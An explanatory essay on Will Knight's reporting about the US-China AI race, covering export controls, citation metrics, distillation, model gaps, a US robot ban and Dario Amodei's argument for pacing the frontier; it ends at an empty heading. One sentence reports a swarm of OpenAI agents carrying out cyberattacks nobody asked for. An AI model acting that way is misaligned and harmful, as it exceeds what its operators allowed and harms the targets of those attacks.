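# Will Knight on the US-China AI race

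## Will Knight's reporting and the idea of an AI race

Will Knight is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for WIRED, an American technology magazine. He has reported from China since 2015, and much of that reporting relates to the "AI race", the idea that the United States and China are competing to be first to build the most capable AI. Knight accepts that the two countries compete, but he is wary of treating this as a contest that only one can win. He wants their researchers to work together on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems reliable, under control and hard to misuse.

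Knight's views matter partly because, in American politics, officials and companies cite the race to justify lighter regulation, more public spending and restrictions on trade. This use of the idea, the race narrative, is almost as old as his reporting on Chinese AI.

### Career and beat

Knight began at New Scientist, a British science weekly, soon after college. AI was then in one of its "winters", periods when interest and funding fall. In Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023), a podcast interview with the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, he recalled buying a textbook with one small chapter on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. He also interviewed Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Knight concluded from that period that when people see a machine do one thing well, they imagine it has general intelligence.

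Knight moved to the American magazine MIT Technology Review in 2008, and its staff page, *Will Knight*, lists him as senior editor for AI. Stanford HAI's short biography, also titled *Will Knight*, mentions China's AI boom as one of his subjects there. In a profile for the language-learning project Chineasy, again titled *Will Knight*, he wrote that he first went to China in 2015 to report on the country's growing skill in robotics, and left determined to learn some of the language before returning. He was still publishing at MIT Technology Review in October 2019. WIRED then hired him to cover AI, as the trade site Talking Biz News reported, and he now writes articles and a newsletter called AI Lab there.

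In 2023, Knight told Carnegie Council that his beat came down to "the power of particular companies, international relations, and the rights of individuals". China clearly falls under international relations, but in his account the three are connected. He expected little meaningful regulation in the United States, because the government saw AI as an economic and military advantage and because very rich companies were lobbying to get ahead of any rules. Much of what passed for regulation looked to him like "theater". His forecast held up well at first, as President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. But by the summer of 2026, Trump had signed his own order asking companies to give the government oversight of new models before release, which would not have been expected from Knight's account of the incentives.

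### What people mean by "race"

The word "race" covers at least three claims: that the US and China compete, that only one can win, and that the contest resembles an arms race. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the others.

The claim that the United States and China compete is the easiest to support. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote that the two "keep racing to develop increasingly powerful models" and that China was catching up fast although it could not buy the most advanced chips or the machines that make them. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead, that China was second and "trailing substantially", and that Washington wanted to keep the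 lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Bessent and Sacks disagree about the size of the lead, and researchers can partly settle this by comparing models, chips and rates of adoption. Neither statement implies that the country behind gains nothing.

The claim that only one side can win is much stronger. It makes the contest zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The White House adopted this claim in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In the opening passage, as quoted by Asia Times, it wrote, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and compared the contest with the space race, which America won. The claim depends on a lead turning into a lasting victory, and people give two explanations of how that could happen. The first involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually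 taken to mean AI that can do any mental task a person can. If AGI arrives suddenly and its first owner can use it to pull away from everyone else, second place is worth little. The second explanation is commercial. It holds that countries that build on American chips and models will keep using American standards, so the aim is to have as much of the world as possible running on American technology.

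Each mechanism has a weak point. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, objected on the Brookings podcast that nobody will get "some big memo once we reach AGI", and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If AGI arrives gradually, there may be no single moment when the race ends. The commercial mechanism doesn't require such a moment, but countries can share a market. It gives the United States a reason to want a larger portion, but doesn't show that China must end up with none.

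The third claim is that this is an arms race, a term from military history. In a strict arms race, two states build up weapons because each fears the other's, and both spend heavily without becoming safer. Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, said in another clip on the same podcast that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". AI has military uses, but as the podcast's host, Ryan Hass, pointed out, the Trump administration often talks of a race to explain why it wants more energy production and fewer rules for AI companies. Power plants and chatbots are not weapons in the ordinary sense, and calling the whole effort an arms race lends them the urgency of AI's military uses.

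Knight had touched on this in 2023, after reporting on the US Navy's experiments with autonomous vessels. He told Carnegie Council that some people in the Pentagon had a strong incentive to spread the word that they were racing to adopt AI, because this would sow doubt among rivals, especially China. He had also been reading military history, where the rush to adopt a technology "can sometimes become a self-fulfilling prophecy", though he added that he was no expert. On this account, an arms race could start if one side publicized its rush to adopt a technology and the other believed it, even if neither side's technology worked especially well.

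### How the race narrative took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, dates American fears of losing to China to 2017. That year China's State Council, or cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used it to their advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

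The idea gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under the defense act for 2019. Its 15 members included technologists, business executives and national security professionals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The commission released its final report on 1 March 2021. The report was 756 pages long, according to *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*, an article on the defense news site The War Zone.

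In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as an equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. All three senses of "race" appear in the letter. Schmidt and Work wrote that competition is good in itself because it speeds up innovation, that AI tools may be "weapons of first resort" in future wars, and that the United States "must win" wherever AI intensifies its strategic contest with China. But they wanted the country to "race together with partners" on projects such as the discovery of vaccines. They used winner-takes-all language only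 for the areas of AI that intensify the contest with China, a limit that later versions of the narrative tended to drop.

The commission also called for tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went further, with rules meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave national security and foreign policy as the reasons and singled out the chips' military applications. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a small circle of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The rules preceded ChatGPT by a month, so the chatbot's success cannot have prompted them, but it did change the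 reasoning around them. Senior officials came to think that AGI might be near and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance, which made chips look like the way to determine who got there first. Whether the controls have held China back or taught it to do without American suppliers is still disputed.

Trump kept the idea of an AI race but changed what winning meant. His administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) contrasted this with the approach of Biden's officials, who he thought had seen a race that "could be led, though not necessarily won". A country trying to stay ahead in a race with no finish line can still work on dangers that both countries face. But if everything depends on finishing first,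 safeguards against bias or misinformation matter only as far as they affect the result.

The argument that the US must win the race has served as a reason both for loosening restrictions on chip sales to China and for tightening them. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said winning meant that the world runs on American technology. On that view, a Chinese company using American chips is a customer worth keeping. But the official web page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* promises stricter enforcement of the chip controls and the closing of loopholes in the rules on chipmaking equipment.

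Transformer attributes this elasticity largely to self-interest. AI companies and defense contractors wanted contracts, investment and freedom from regulation, and citing China worked in Washington. The article acknowledges that some who make the argument believe it, and that Transformer's main funder also financed research groups that shaped Biden's policy. Its evidence about motives is strong, but a company can profit from saying something true, so motive alone cannot show that the claim is wrong.

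American and Chinese reactions to one model suggest another reason the idea of a race is hard to dislodge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to the best American models. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips made less powerful to comply with the export rules. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) found that US officials took the use of those chips as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed. Both sides then had grounds for more spending and more barriers, and the results could be cited as further evidence of a race. This explains well how the narrative reinforces itself. It gives weaker support to Liu and Widder's further conclusion that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", because a real rivalry would produce much of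 the same commentary. Edelman, for one, thinks the race is more of an after-the-fact rationalization in the United States and more deeply built into policy in China.

### Telling Knight's views from those around them

Knight is a reporter and has published no manifesto on China. His articles mix his opinions with those of the people he interviews, and editors may have written the headlines. The clearest example is his June 2026 WIRED article about researchers' worries over AI safety, *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. Knight's opening is calmer than the headline. He describes a conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, as full of "fascinating sessions", so readers cannot safely attribute the headline's panic to him.

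The same care is needed with the episode of Uncanny Valley, WIRED's podcast, in which Knight discussed that trip later in the summer. According to the episode's summary, the race "has long been framed as a zero-sum game", and the host, Zoë Schiffer, brings up the term in her introduction. Knight first uses it to describe opinion in China. His impression is that the Chinese feel they are competing with the United States but see "less of a zero-sum game", in which neither country has to beat the other to succeed. He bases this on the researchers and companies he visited, so it may not hold for the Chinese government or its armed forces. The episode's best-known phrase comes from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, who told Knight that AI does not need "a Chernobyl moment". Knight added that he thought such an event would look like a financial crash set off by AI systems, or a hacking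 spree by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to carry out tasks.

Knight usually signals when he is giving his own opinion. On the podcast, he says "This is just my opinion" before describing the Trump administration's early view of AI safety, and "to my mind" before arguing that the United States should assume China will improve and try to "out-compete" it. He calls American cuts to science funding "the biggest scandal, personally". On cooperation, he first cautiously reports "a sort of sense" among researchers that the two countries might need to work together, then says outright that more collaboration would be a good thing. In 2023, he told Carnegie Council that he found it alarming how hawkish Washington had become about China.

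Most of Knight's writing is about subjects other than the AI race, such as machine learning, robots and self-driving cars. He discusses the race mainly in the articles on China he wrote for MIT Technology Review between 2017 and 2019, the 2023 interview, and the article and podcast that came out of his 2026 trip. The articles contain most of the evidence he has gathered, but the interview and podcast are a better guide to his opinions because he answers questions there about what he thinks.

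## How he judges claims of Chinese progress

In 2017 Knight toured Chinese companies and laboratories for a long feature, "China's AI Awakening". A translation later appeared in *China Tech* (2018), a Japanese collection of MIT Technology Review articles. Knight came away convinced that although the West may have invented AI, the technology's future was taking shape in China. A one-line summary headed *To Grow Stronger, China Has to Grow More Slowly* presented the article as a call to copy China's AI "revolution" instead of fearing it. The main thing to copy was the effort. Many people in the West worried that AI would destroy jobs and widen inequality, while Chinese political and business leaders expected it to revive a slowing economy and were spending accordingly.

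The feature opens, however, with the success of an American program. At a tournament on the island of Hainan, a poker program called Lengpudashi, or "cold poker master", easily beat dozens of human opponents while millions watched online. Researchers in Pittsburgh had built it, which Knight wrote was hard for many Chinese to accept. During the same trip, AlphaGo beat China's best Go players. It caused excitement in China too, and it was also foreign, built by Google's sister company DeepMind.

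Knight saw many reasons to believe China would meet the goals of its government's 2017 AI plan. The plan set two targets on the way to 2030: matching the West's AI within three years and making major breakthroughs by 2025. Chinese officials had promised a high-speed rail network in the early 2000s, and by 2017 it was the most advanced in the world. China also had plenty of engineers and few obstacles to collecting personal data. Some of its progress had already happened without much notice. The search company Baidu, for example, matched human performance at speech recognition a year before Microsoft did.

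The comparison with railways is weaker than it looks, because a government that builds railways is mostly deploying technology that already works. Money and determination are a good guide to the outcome there, but a poorer guide to discoveries. Some of Knight's sources also had a stake in Chinese AI. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and the former head of Google China, helped organize the poker tournament, and Knight first watched him at MIT, recruiting Chinese students for his new AI institute in Beijing. But Lee did not oversell China, telling the students that the United States and Canada had the best researchers, while China had hundreds of good ones and far more data. Knight was also skeptical at times. When a machine in a Beijing restaurant photographed him and rated him healthy, he thought it couldn't possibly work.

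China missed the plan's first target. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, five years after the government had launched its plan. China's advantage in data may have mattered less than Knight and Lee expected. Hundreds of millions of app users greatly help in training a system to recognize faces, but language models learn largely from text that anyone can collect. Chinese companies later built models close to the best, though some years later than the plan had promised.

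### What citations can measure

In March 2019 Knight wrote an article for MIT Technology Review about an attempt to measure China's progress directly. He began by explaining that earlier studies had shown China produced more papers mentioning terms such as "deep learning", but that it was hard to tell how good the papers were. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle, thought citations could settle this, because researchers tend to cite work that has influenced them.

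In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analyzed more than two million AI papers published through the end of 2018. They ranked each year's papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the most-cited ones. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. They then fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines until they crossed. On this basis, China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

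The projection for the top 10% deserves more trust than the one for the top 1%. In the top 10%, only 2.5 percentage points separated the countries, and the lines crossed little more than a year after the data ended. The projection for the top 1% extends a five-year trend seven years into the future. Knight later complained about extrapolation in another context, telling Carnegie Council in 2023 that even people within the field were "extrapolating massively" from recent advances in language models.

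In his 2019 article, he also warned of "reasons to be cautious" about the projections. He phoned Lee, who agreed that China had momentum but said "the time horizon is farther out". Lee pointed out that most of the world's most influential individual scientists were still in the United States, which was also well ahead in best-paper awards at major conferences. Lee asked whether deep learning would exist without Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of its pioneers. This is a serious objection to measuring a country's research by its share of highly cited papers, since a paper that founds a field counts no more than any other in the same citation bracket. Lee's caution is somewhat more credible because he invests in Chinese AI and was arguing against a result favorable to China.

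Oren Etzioni, one of the study's two authors, had a different interest. He wanted Washington to increase research funding and commit to visas for AI students and experts, and he presented the study as a wake-up call. But he also told Knight, "It's not a zero-sum game, but it isn't a picnic either."

Cady and Etzioni acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Citations are a noisy measure of influence, and they build up slowly, so they may understate recent Chinese work. Cady and Etzioni also sorted institutions partly by web address, counting any that ended in .com or .edu as American, so they misclassified the Chinese company Alibaba. That error was small, because fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had an author at a .com address. A larger uncertainty is whether researchers prefer to cite their compatriots, which Cady and Etzioni had not yet examined. If they do, a country with many authors will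 collect citations just because of its size.

The broad trend they saw has continued. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, China leads in both papers and citations. Chinese researchers received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers, compared with 12.6% for the United States, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*. These totals fit the projections for the top 50% and top 10%, but they cannot confirm the projected dates.

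The United States still had more of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, with 46 to China's 41. In 2021 it had 64 to China's 33, so the gap shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. At that pace it would have closed during 2025, the year in the original projection. But 100 papers is a much smaller group than the top 1%, which would have held more than 1,400 papers in 2018. Lee's doubt about the timing therefore remains unresolved, at least for the most influential work.

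Citations have also become a worse guide to who has the best AI. Companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how they train their most resource-intensive systems. Much of the most important American work now never appears in a paper, so no one can cite it. Stanford HAI's report lists 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the accompanying web page, lists 59 and 35, but the United States leads by about five to three in both.

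Patents show a similar split. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but more than half of the citations in later patents are to American ones, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

### Copying and original work

Knight wrote in 2017 that most Chinese companies were moving beyond copies of Western business models and investing heavily in research. He was addressing an older version of a charge often made by people who discount China's progress, that its companies merely copy. He also concluded from Tencent's history that a company doesn't have to be first in a technology to have great influence. In 2011 the Chinese company released a simple messaging app modeled on an existing American service. The app became WeChat, which added payments, news and games and had 889 million daily users by the time of his visit.

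"Copying" a language model can refer to quite different practices. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, from the American company Meta. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The labs depended on Meta's work, but Meta had released it for others to build on.

Distillation is more contentious. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can pass on some of the stronger model's skill for little more than the price of the queries. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of his trip, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, praises the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models but acknowledges accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude.

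An American lab has an obvious reason to object to distillation, because it pays for the research and a competitor gets part of the benefit. Distillation also makes China's progress harder to judge, because a distilled model's test scores may overstate what its developer could have achieved alone. A lab that relies on another lab's answers has to wait for that lab to improve, and it should start to fall behind if American companies manage to cut off its access.

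Distillation is hard to detect from a model's output. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He found that versions 5.1 and 5.2 of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew pelicans very different from those of other models, while versions 5.3 and 5.4 drew ones much closer to those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Distillation could produce this change, but so could ordinary improvement, since there are a limited number of ways to draw a good pelican on a bicycle.

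The best evidence of original engineering comes from DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that the company was little known in the West before it released R1, and that its iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for less than $6 million on about 2,000 chips, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. In a discussion published in 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sam Winter-Levy warned that the sum almost certainly left out the cost of buying the chips, building the data centers and hiring the staff. But he thought DeepSeek had clearly trained a highly capable model more efficiently than its American competitors. A lab might save some training by using another model's answers, but it wouldn't learn from them how to get more work out of each chip.

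Some observers doubted that companies with tighter budgets could repeat DeepSeek's success, because DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund that gave it money without conditions. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, Moonshot did so in July 2025 with Kimi K2, and the developers of Z.ai, Qwen and MiniMax followed. The same article describes DeepSeek's engineers as trained within China. This supports what Knight wrote about Chinese talent in 2017, when the country's best students would normally have gone to Silicon Valley.

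Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) traces several leading computer scientists to one university laboratory and attributes their pursuit of OpenAI and Anthropic to both "ingenuity and imitation". That seems fair, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

### The gap in models and computing power

On some measures the best Chinese models are very close to the best American ones. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in February 2025 R1 scored 1,400 points on a widely used leaderboard, 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1. It also reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 2.7% ahead of the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0. Despite the headline, the American lead was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, though still small. A 2.7%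 lead is about 40 points, and if the points work like chess ratings, as they do on the best-known leaderboards, people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

Later in 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own set of benchmarks. Willison noted that it cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5. Chan (2026) found in *The Beijing Brief* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models, through Kimi, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

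Other evidence points to a wider gap. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag is compatible with a small difference in leaderboard scores, which may reveal little about performance on the long, complicated tasks where the newest models stand out. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much is due to Chinese labs losing American models to learn from, because they are also short of chips.

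The shortage of computing power is easier to see. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it could not meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that open weights help in this position because other companies can run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot's reach does not depend entirely on its supply of chips.

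Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has shown that a company can train a large model without American hardware. In 2025 it used more than 6,000 of its Ascend chips to train a model with 718 billion parameters, as Peng (2025) reported. But one training run doesn't show that Huawei can make enough chips for China's other labs.

Knight's 2017 feature looks better on some of these measures than on others. He expected capable engineers, determined companies and state support to make China a leading AI power, and they have. He also wrote that Chinese companies were investing in data centers to match those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Yet nine years later, one of the country's leading labs had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked computing power. He could hardly have foreseen how much computing power language models would need, or that Washington would restrict the supply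 of chips.

Knight did see that Chinese AI would not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. In 2017, Lee's institute aimed to bring AI to thousands of ordinary businesses and had no plan to build the next AlphaGo. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes much the same priorities nine years later, with Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress partly because of the limits they face and partly because Beijing wants them to. For many uses, a lag of some months makes little difference. Labenz used free Chinese models instead of ChatGPT and Claude as guides to Beijing's temples, and found them fast and accurate.

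## Competition, national security and the zero-sum argument

A lag of some months matters a great deal to anyone who thinks AI will decide the balance of military power. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). Knight sees the competition differently. Taken together, his remarks from 2023 and 2026 amount to an argument that AI's value in war is uncertain, that racing to adopt it can create the danger the race is meant to prevent, and that China will keep improving, so American strength depends mainly on American science and industry. If he is right, the United States should compete by investing in itself and rely less on holding China back.

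### How a race can feed itself

Knight's doubts about AI in war come from his reporting on the US Navy's tests of cheap autonomous systems in the Gulf of Oman. He accepted that armed forces had good reason to keep up with technology because it had often decided wars. Cheap drones had just changed the fighting in Ukraine. But he told Carnegie Council that it was "not a slam dunk" that AI works in military settings, and that the rush to deploy it "almost feels like an end unto itself".

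Knight called the race to adopt military technology a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" but didn't explain how that would happen. The usual explanation is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Suppose two governments would each rather hold back than race, as long as the other does the same, but neither can be sure of the other's plans. One speeds up as a precaution. The other takes this as a sign of hostility and speeds up too, which seems to confirm the first government's fear. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for ignoring this dilemma when he writes about China.

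This explanation depends on how likely a government thinks its rival is to hold back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2 and being left behind at 0. If p is the probability that its rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 80% will therefore hold back, and one that puts it at 50% will race, even though both have the same preferences.

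If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, because a sole leader could dominate everyone else, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p. The government then races even if it is certain that its rival won't, so reassurance can't change its decision. Knight's warning about hawkishness is therefore strongest if the prize for getting ahead is modest, but people who want a large American lead think the prize is enormous.

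They may also be too sure of what China will do. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries swapped. Many of the people who made it to Thompson began by saying that they were not experts on China.

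Knight also pointed to a danger that exists even if neither side wants a war. Machine-learning systems sometimes behave unpredictably, and the engineering needed to make them dependable in critical situations was still new in 2023. He thought the United States might become very good at it, but worried more about countries with fewer resources that were "racing to try to find parity". If he is right, pushing a rival further behind could make its weapons less reliable without making it give them up.

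### Room for two winners

Xi Jinping's public language fits Knight's impression that people in China see the competition as less zero-sum. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. But as Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) explains, he was objecting to American restrictions that keep advanced technology out of China. A country under such restrictions benefits from the idea that technology should be shared, so his speech is weak evidence of how his government would behave if China were ahead.

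Whether both countries can win also depends on what they are competing for. If Chinese factories and American hospitals both become more productive, neither country loses. But military power is relative, and a missile defense that works against today's missiles may fail against better ones. The researchers and companies Knight visited work mostly on the commercial side. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies another assumption in the zero-sum view, that whoever reaches AGI first will use it for strategic gain. Better technology alone doesn't guarantee this, because governments choose how to use it.

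Knight still thinks the United States should compete. His own word for what it should do is "out-compete", which is the language of a race, and his objection to cuts in science funding makes sense only if he wants the country to stay strong. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $200 billion for research and for workforce and economic development. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, was supposed to double by 2027, but Congress never provided all the money. According to MIT's *America's Coming Brain Drain*, Congress cut the foundation's budget in 2024 and kept it flat in 2025, when China raised its central government's spending on science and technology by 10%.

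Roach (2025), in *Who's Winning the US-China AI Race?*, goes further than Knight. He expects the country that does more for basic research to win, and thinks China is now better placed in the long run. This is plausible over a generation, since deep learning grew out of decades of academic work. But it is a poor answer to someone who fears that the contest will be over by 2028, because a grant awarded this year may train a student who does important work in the 2030s. Much of the disagreement between Knight and the advocates of a race is about how long the contest will last.

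### What a ban on robots costs

Robotics, the subject that first took Knight to China, is an example of how blocking a rival can make it harder to compete with that rival. At the end of July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, announced a ban on the sale of new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Tech Brew reported that the ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and robot vacuum cleaners. One reason was that robots can collect data about their surroundings. Another was that the government did not want to rely almost completely on Chinese companies, which had shipped 90% of the world's humanoids the year before. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, also spoke of securing "America's critical supply chains", according to DW.

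Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia all bought Chinese-made robots for research through RoboStore, the main North American distributor for the Chinese company Unitree, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Unitree makes some of the most affordable humanoids. A group that studies how robots learn to walk or grip can buy one and work on the software, whereas a more expensive robot leaves less money for everything else. The US restrictions will probably hurt this research gradually. PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* notes that they appear to exempt devices already in use and models the government had approved earlier, so laboratories would be affected most as newer models come out.

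The ban looks like a weak way to slow China down. Companies shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (2026). Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said the ban takes away an important future market but "will not materially slow" China's development of humanoids, because its manufacturers have a huge base at home and can export elsewhere.

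The ban may do more for American industry. Li thought it would protect American developers from competition on price, and RoboStore now plans to build its own robots on Long Island. But protection can also let companies keep their prices high, and American firms are split over the policy. Funding domestic robot makers and exempting research from the ban would be closer to what Knight recommends. That approach would not address the worry about data collection, at least in laboratories that kept their Chinese robots.

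### The case for an American lead

Amodei has argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI because even a tie would be dangerous. In early 2025, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he imagined a "bipolar world" in which both countries have powerful AI, and he doubted that it would stay balanced. He argued that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and that its large industrial base would help turn equal AI into "a commanding lead on the global stage".

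His position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is less like ordinary race rhetoric, because he wants AI companies to slow down. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next ones. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He argued that even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger.

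Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could overtake them, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this account, a lead is valuable because it gives companies time to be cautious. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

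If China is at most about nine months behind, as Ahmed estimated in November, the lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei would like to gain. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped evasion of the export controls and distillation by Chinese labs. Even that lead may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

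Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race among AI companies and is preparing to go public. Tighter limits on Chinese labs would weaken some of its competitors. However, according to the 2025 Senate testimony of its representative Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic turns away customers in China and, since September 2025, majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Chhabra called it the only leading AI company to go that far. Anthropic's interests are a reason to check Amodei's argument closely, as Bauschard does.

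Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defenses or more AI in its factories, and a lead on a leaderboard might vanish with the next release. The advantage that matters is a specific one the other side cannot counter, such as a cyberattack it cannot detect or recover from. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained troops to turn a better model into better drones.

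Amodei partly anticipated this point about factories in 2025. He worried about parity because China has the larger industrial base, and he wanted superior AI to make up for it. His argument therefore depends on the size of the lead, and he has not shown that one or two years would offset China's capacity to manufacture drones. Nor has anyone shown how reliably a small lead would grow. AI that helps build better AI could widen the gap, which would strengthen the case for getting there first. But the country behind can still copy some of the results, and a leader that slows down for safety would widen the gap less.

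There is better evidence for the more modest claim that AI and autonomy matter in war. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), testimony to the Senate banking committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war. He also cited Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched autonomous drones deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft. These cases weaken Knight's suggestion in 2023 that military AI often isn't useful. They don't establish that the country with the best general-purpose model will dominate, since neither Israel nor Ukraine leads in building such models. Both got their results from intelligence, planning and skillful use of the technology they had.

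A very large American lead might provoke the conflict it is meant to deter. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might attack American interests or move against Taiwan, the center of advanced chipmaking, before the advantage became permanent. This is the most dangerous form of Knight's self-fulfilling prophecy, but it is a scenario and does not prove that Chinese leaders think this way.

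### Whether export controls protect the lead

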